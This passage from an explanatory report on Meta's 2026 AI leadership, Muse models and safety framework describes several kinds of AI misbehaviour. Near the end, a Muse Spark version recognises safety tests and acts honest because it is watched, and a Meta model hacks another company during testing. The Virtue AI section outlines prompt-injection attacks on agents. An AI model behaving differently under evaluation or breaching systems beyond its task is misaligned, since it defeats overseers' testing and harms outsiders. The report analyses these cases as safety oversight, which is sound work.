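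Wang attributed the result to a single point of view, which he said large organisations usually lose when every product manager adds something. He said that if one person's view ran through all of Muse, it was Friedman's. This is the best available answer to who runs Muse, but it describes creative control, and someone under Friedman may well manage the app from day to day. Wang also had a reason to be generous, since he was promoting a successful product and praising a close colleague. But his account agrees with Friedman's public replies, and executives rarely give a subordinate the main credit for a product they could have claimed themselves.

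### Who speaks for product direction

Wang still speaks publicly about where Meta's AI products are going, although Friedman controls their design. At a Bloomberg conference on 4 June 2026, Wang said that health would be the main difference between Meta's next models and those of its competitors, and the ability most likely to reach billions of people through its apps (The News International's *Meta's chief AI officer says health will define its future models* (2026)). Models are Wang's direct responsibility, but his statement, made in his own name, was also a decision about what Meta's products will be for.

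Wang also says he made an even larger choice. He told Senra that he had argued from the start for personal AI instead of agents that write software, because people come to Meta's apps for their interests and friends, not for work. Early in 2026 much of the industry regarded such agents as the most important use of AI, and Anthropic was far ahead in them. On Cheeky Pint in October, where he appeared with Wang, Zuckerberg similarly said that Wang had concentrated early on training models to understand images and video because people use Meta's services for things that require this.

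The August 2025 chart put training in one group and products in another, but by 2026 the division was less clear. During Muse's development the team kept a spreadsheet of more than a hundred things the agent had to do, each with a standard for "acceptable" and a lower one that would block the release. They went through the list again with every new version of the model. Wang gave the example of a version that passed 80 items and failed 20, which was not good enough. The first version to pass every item was one trained specially for Muse. TBD Lab was therefore training the model to meet product requirements, and neither Wang nor Friedman could have finished Muse without the other's group.

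Wang also did some of the marketing, posting many jokes on X about Muse's mascot. Friedman told colleagues he had expected to learn a lot about Muse's users but had mostly learned what Wang was thinking.

### Changes to the structure since 2025

The four groups have lasted longer than Meta's earlier arrangements. SuanNi's summary of Wang's interview in May 2026 still lists TBD Lab, FAIR and Friedman's product group, with Friedman in the same job. The podcast's description also places Friedman, Gross and Zhao in Meta's AI hierarchy (Core Memory, *Meta's AI Chief On AI Beef, New Models And Life With Zuck*, 2026).

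Gross's role changed most clearly. According to SuanNi, he was by then in charge of computing infrastructure and led Meta's purchases of the chips on which it trains and runs its models. This matters more to TBD Lab than his earlier product work did, because computing power limits the size of the models the lab can train. Santosh Janardhan, Meta's head of infrastructure, also has a say in the amount of computing power available. He became co-head of the Meta Compute unit in January 2026, according to 钛媒体's *Meta基础设施主管与工程联席主管将于2027年离职*. In November he announced that he would leave in 2027 after 17 years at the company. Dave Brown, who joined Meta in 2026 after almost two decades at Amazon, will succeed him as infrastructure chief (Quasim (2026), in *Meta's Indian American infrastructure chief Santosh Janardhan to step down*).

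On the research side, Meta appointed the computer scientist Dawn Song as vice president of AI research in June 2026. Hale (2026), in *New Meta AI research chief says the next frontier is AI agents*, calls Song the company's "new AI research chief". Readers could easily take this to mean Zhao's job, but Song's appointment is not evidence that Zhao lost it.

In September 2026 Meta also began asking some engineers in a division called Applied AI to become managers again, as part of a reorganisation there (dpa-AFX, *Meta Asks Some AI Employees To Become Managers Again In New Reorganization*, 2026). The division's name resembles that of Friedman's group, but this is not enough to show that they are the same. Tronco (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg's Meta bet that AI would shrink its management ranks*, points out that Meta had spent the previous year telling its managers to write code. Wang showed no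 sign of doing the same as Applied AI in TBD Lab. When he spoke to Senra a month later, he still presented having 200 direct reports as a stand against bureaucracy.

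## Models, departures and AI safety under Wang in 2026

MSL released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026, nine months after Wang took charge. According to Fortune (2026), Meta had spent that time rebuilding the architecture, data and training methods behind its models, and claimed it could now match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computing power. This compares Muse Spark only with Meta's own earlier Llama 4 family, whose poor reception had led to Wang's appointment. Meta called Muse Spark the first step on a "scaling ladder", meaning it would use each model to test its methods before paying for a larger one.

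Muse Spark 1.1 followed on 9 July. Zuckerberg promoted its low cost, and Meta did not compare it with the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Fortune (2026) checked a leaderboard for an open-source coding benchmark and found that Muse Spark 1.1 ranked behind Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Zuckerberg's June 2025 memo had aimed to reach the frontier within about a year, and the lab had not done so, at least in coding.

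The Muse app, the personal agent that Friedman shaped, did better with the public. Witman reports that it launched in the United States on 8 September, quickly became the most popular free app in Apple's App Store and passed 2.5 million downloads in about two weeks. The download count comes from the research firm Sensor Tower, not Meta, but it doesn't show how many people kept using the app. It is also weak evidence of how TBD Lab's models compare with other laboratories' models. The app topped the charts a month before Meta released its strongest models, and people download an assistant for many reasons besides its model.

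Those models, Muse Wonder and the more capable Muse Wonder Full, came out on 12 October and are the lab's first that Meta calls frontier-class. In *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic*, Fried (2026) described the launch as a major milestone and an important test of Meta's investment in AI. Meta trained both models at Prometheus, its gigawatt-scale data centre. In its launch post, Meta reports state-of-the-art results on tests of agents, memory and coding. It also tested the models on work in law, finance and health, the field Wang had singled out in June. Developers can build on Muse Wonder, but Meta offers Muse Wonder Full only to subscribers of Muse Code, its coding product. A few days later, Meta released Muse Spark with open weights, so outsiders can download and modify it, as they could with Llama.

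After Llama 4, Meta had particular reason to show that its models' test scores reflected broader ability. Developers complain of "benchmaxxing", which is training a model so closely to popular tests that it does well on them and disappoints elsewhere. For the launch, Meta's researchers compared Muse Wonder Full with the older Muse Spark 1.3 on tasks they had focused on in the later stages of training and on tasks they had not. They ran each model several times with different amounts of computing power for reasoning. Both models did better on the unfamiliar tasks when given more computing power, but Muse Wonder Full did better on them than a Muse Spark model with the same score on the familiar tasks would have. Meta attributes this to Muse Wonder Full's larger base model, the version that exists before those later stages of training.

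This is the right kind of test, because a model trained only to do well on benchmarks would show the opposite pattern. It doesn't show how Muse Wonder compares with competitors on unfamiliar work, since Meta chose the tasks and compared it only with another Meta model.

### Spending and staff

Meta expects capital spending of $130 billion to $145 billion in 2026, up from $72.2 billion in 2025. The middle of that range is almost ten times what Meta invested in Scale when it hired Wang. The spending covers the whole company, including the machines that run Facebook and Instagram, not just TBD Lab. But Wang's models are a large part of the justification for it, and Witman writes that investors have flinched at each increase.

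Wang recalled that Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, warned at an executive gathering in Hawaii at the end of 2025 that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms". MSL had not yet released a model.

TBD Lab both lost and gained well-known researchers during the year. Albergotti (2026) reported in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* that Tulloch was leaving in September. Tulloch had come from the start-up Thinking Machines Lab and drew attention as one of the best-paid employees in the industry. A person briefed on the matter said he had delayed his departure until Muse was released. Albergotti could not establish why Tulloch left, and the delay suggests only that it was not because of a sudden quarrel.

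Luke Metz arrived two weeks before that news. He had left OpenAI for Thinking Machines in 2024 and returned to OpenAI early in 2026. Fried (2026), in *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*, wrote that Metz would report to Wang, which fits Wang's claim to manage nearly all of the lab's researchers directly. Denny Zhou, who founded the reasoning team for Google's Gemini models and helped develop chain-of-thought methods, had reportedly joined TBD Lab some months before June. The lab could therefore still recruit leading researchers a year after its first wave of hiring, though Metz's career shows that they may not stay long at any company.

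### The Virtue AI team

In June 2026 MSL hired the founders and other staff of Virtue AI. The company's tools attack a customer's AI system before release to find weak points, a practice called red teaming, and block dangerous behaviour once the system is in use. Founders Dawn Song, Bo Li and Sanmi Koyejo were to stress-test and improve Meta's safety protocols, according to *Meta poaches top talent from Virtue AI* (Hutchinson, 2026). Song, the new vice president of AI research, is a professor at Berkeley and one of the most cited researchers in computer security.

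雷峰网's *独家解读丨为什么是 Virtue AI？*, a Chinese article from July 2026, gives Li's reasons for joining. Meta was already a Virtue customer, and the team was drawn by Meta's work on personal agents. A chatbot's mistakes are usually limited to what it says, but an agent with access to someone's email and files can also take harmful actions. An attacker might hide instructions in a web page or message that the agent reads and obeys. A series of steps that each look reasonable, such as reading a file, calling a tool and changing a setting, may also combine to leak private data. Li therefore thought that safety staff had to work on an agent's permissions, tools and monitoring from the start of its design, and not just test the model before launch.

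The team still hesitated. Its members discussed whether they would keep their freedom to do research, whether Meta would keep them together, and what they owed existing customers. Their main concern was whether they could influence Meta's core systems or would end up at the edge of the company. The team chose Meta over other interested firms partly because of where it would sit in the organisation.

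机器之心's *计算机安全第一人宋晓冬，加入Meta*, a Chinese report on the hiring, says Song reported directly to Nat Friedman. It also calls Friedman the head of MSL, which is Wang's job, so it is not fully reliable on Meta's structure. The reporting line is still plausible, because Friedman's group was building the agent that Virtue's skills suited best. If the report is right about it, Meta placed the team on the product side rather than in the lab that trains the models, and Song, despite a title that mentions research, answered to neither Wang nor Zhao.

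On 2 October, a little over three months after the hiring, Meta said it was letting the Virtue employees go. Meta spokesman Andy Stone told Gold (2026, *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*) that "the arrangement didn't work out as planned", and blamed clashing work styles. He added that MSL remained focused on AI safety, alignment and frontier risk.

Song probably left too. Gold wrote of employees hired from Virtue, and Song was the most prominent of them. A Korean report published the next day, *메타, AI 안전 전문가들 영입 3개월 만에 해고..."AI 안전 연구는 지속"* (전, 2026), names Song, Li and Koyejo as the people Meta had brought in before it dismissed the group. Neither Stone's statement nor the Korean report says specifically that Song left or that she was an exception.

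Meta's explanation, "clashing work styles", is vague. A team used to academic freedom may have disliked working at Meta's pace. Or the dispute may have been about how much say safety staff should have over a product due out in September, which is close to what the team had worried about before joining. 전 quotes nobody from Virtue, so there is no good way to choose between these readings. Either way, the timing is awkward for Meta, which parted with specialists in agent security less than four weeks after releasing an agent to the public and ten days before launching Muse Wonder.

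After their departure, MSL still has a separate team for preparedness, red teaming and alignment, which co-wrote the safety report on Muse Spark 1.1 two weeks after the Virtue hiring. That team's work feeds into the formal procedure for approving a model, in which Wang has the main role.

### Who approves a release

Zuckerberg has argued that the companies developing AI should set its pace themselves rather than leave that to outside regulation, so it matters who inside Meta can hold a model back. The rules are in Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, a revised policy that the company published with Muse Spark in April. It covers three kinds of catastrophic risk: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control, which Meta defines as people losing the ability to direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system, with no feasible way to regain it.

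Meta imagines how a disaster could happen, then tests whether a model would contribute substantially to it. The tests normally use a version of the model without its safeguards. The result is one of three ratings.

| Rating before safeguards | When it applies | What Meta may do |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate or lower | The model could not contribute substantially to a catastrophe | Release it |
| High | Releasing the model could contribute substantially to one | Release it only if proven safeguards bring the risk down to moderate or lower |
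| Critical | Merely continuing to develop the model could contribute substantially, or its release would make a catastrophe possible in a way nothing else does and no safeguard could fix that | Continue development only if the risk is acceptable, and release it only on the same condition as for "high" |

The framework assigns these decisions to posts rather than to named people. As chief AI officer, Wang oversees the whole process of testing and safeguards. A director of alignment and risk carries it out under his supervision, and the two of them set the rating. Before a launch, research and product teams review the remaining risk, with reviewers from other fields if necessary. The decision is then to approve the model, demand more safeguards or ask for more tests.

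Meta describes that last step in two ways. In one passage, the chief AI officer "or" the director may approve a model, while in another, release requires the chief AI officer's approval. Either way, Wang would have the final word within MSL if he and the director disagreed, because the director works for him.

The framework's rules for approving a release give the chief scientist no role. Zhao may well take part when the research teams review a model, and he spoke of aligning superintelligence when he was appointed. But if he thought a model was unsafe, he would have to persuade Wang or use his direct access to Zuckerberg to stop it.

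Wang therefore leads the lab that builds the models, has heard from the chief financial officer how much depends on their success, and decides whether they are safe enough to release. This arrangement has the advantage that the person with the most power over a model is also responsible for it, and nobody has to persuade a distant committee before stopping a launch. But Wang has to overrule his own interest whenever safety conflicts with the schedule.

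Meta has some checks. All launches go through a company-wide risk review, an internal governance group examines how product teams manage risk, and the board oversees compliance. The teams that train a model do not see some of the safety tests, so they cannot train it to pass them. Employees can report violations anonymously, and Meta promises to protect those who do so in good faith. But the reports go to Wang and the director as well as to the governance group, which is uncomfortable if the complaint is about one of Wang's decisions.

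The numerical limits leave these officials a good deal of judgement. For cyberattacks, Meta starts with simple hacking exercises and gives the model ten attempts at each. If the model solves fewer than 75% of the exercises in every category, Meta rates the risk moderate or lower. The ten attempts make this limit stricter than it sounds, because a model that succeeds on only 13% of single attempts has about a 75% chance of at least one success in ten, if the attempts are independent. Meta treats a model that reaches the limit as high risk and cannot release it until it has gone through harder exercises, such as breaking into a realistic company network without setting off alarms.

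The example Meta gives for biological weapons is looser. On one test, a model should refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time when someone uses known tricks to get round its safeguards. Meta says it may raise these thresholds for riskier models and that it continues to monitor models after release. Refusals offer even less protection in an open-weight model such as the October version of Muse Spark, because users can train them away. Under the framework, Meta therefore plans for attackers who modify open models in this way.

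### Meta's ratings of its own models

Meta has published safety reports on several Muse models. It found elevated chemical and biological risks in the original Muse Spark before safeguards, as PulseAugur's *Meta AI releases Muse Spark safety report detailing risk assessments* summarises, and judged the remaining risk acceptable. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* gives the same ratings to a version in which several agents work on a problem together. Muse Spark 1.1 reached "high" risk before safeguards and "moderate or lower" after them, which was enough for release under the framework. Meta (2026) credits that report to two teams, not to named individuals.

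Loss of control is the risk closest to Wang's own writing. In one of the framework's scenarios, AI development speeds up until new abilities appear faster than Meta can test for them, much like the "intelligence recursion" in his 2025 paper. Meta rated Muse Spark 1.1's loss-of-control risk as moderate or lower, even without safeguards.

A finding about the original Muse Spark weakens that reassurance. Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, examined a version from shortly before launch and found that it recognised tests more often than any other model Apollo had observed. It often identified a situation as an "alignment trap" and reasoned that it should be honest because someone was evaluating it. If a model behaves well because it is being tested, the test is poor evidence of how it behaves otherwise. Recognising a test is not dangerous by itself, though, and Muse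 Spark may be just as honest when nobody is evaluating it. In the framework, Meta lists the ability to recognise tests among those that could make its safety tests misleading.

Testing can also do harm directly. In August 2026 CNN reported, in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, that a Meta model had got into another company's systems during a test, and Meta confirmed it. The framework mostly covers what happens after a release, but it has Meta test models at full strength and usually without safeguards, so a poorly isolated test can put outsiders at risk before anyone has approved the model. Within Meta, Wang is responsible for such a failure because the framework puts the chief AI officer in charge of the entire testing process. The framework also commits Meta to updating a model's safety report if a major incident materially changes the assessment of its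 risks.
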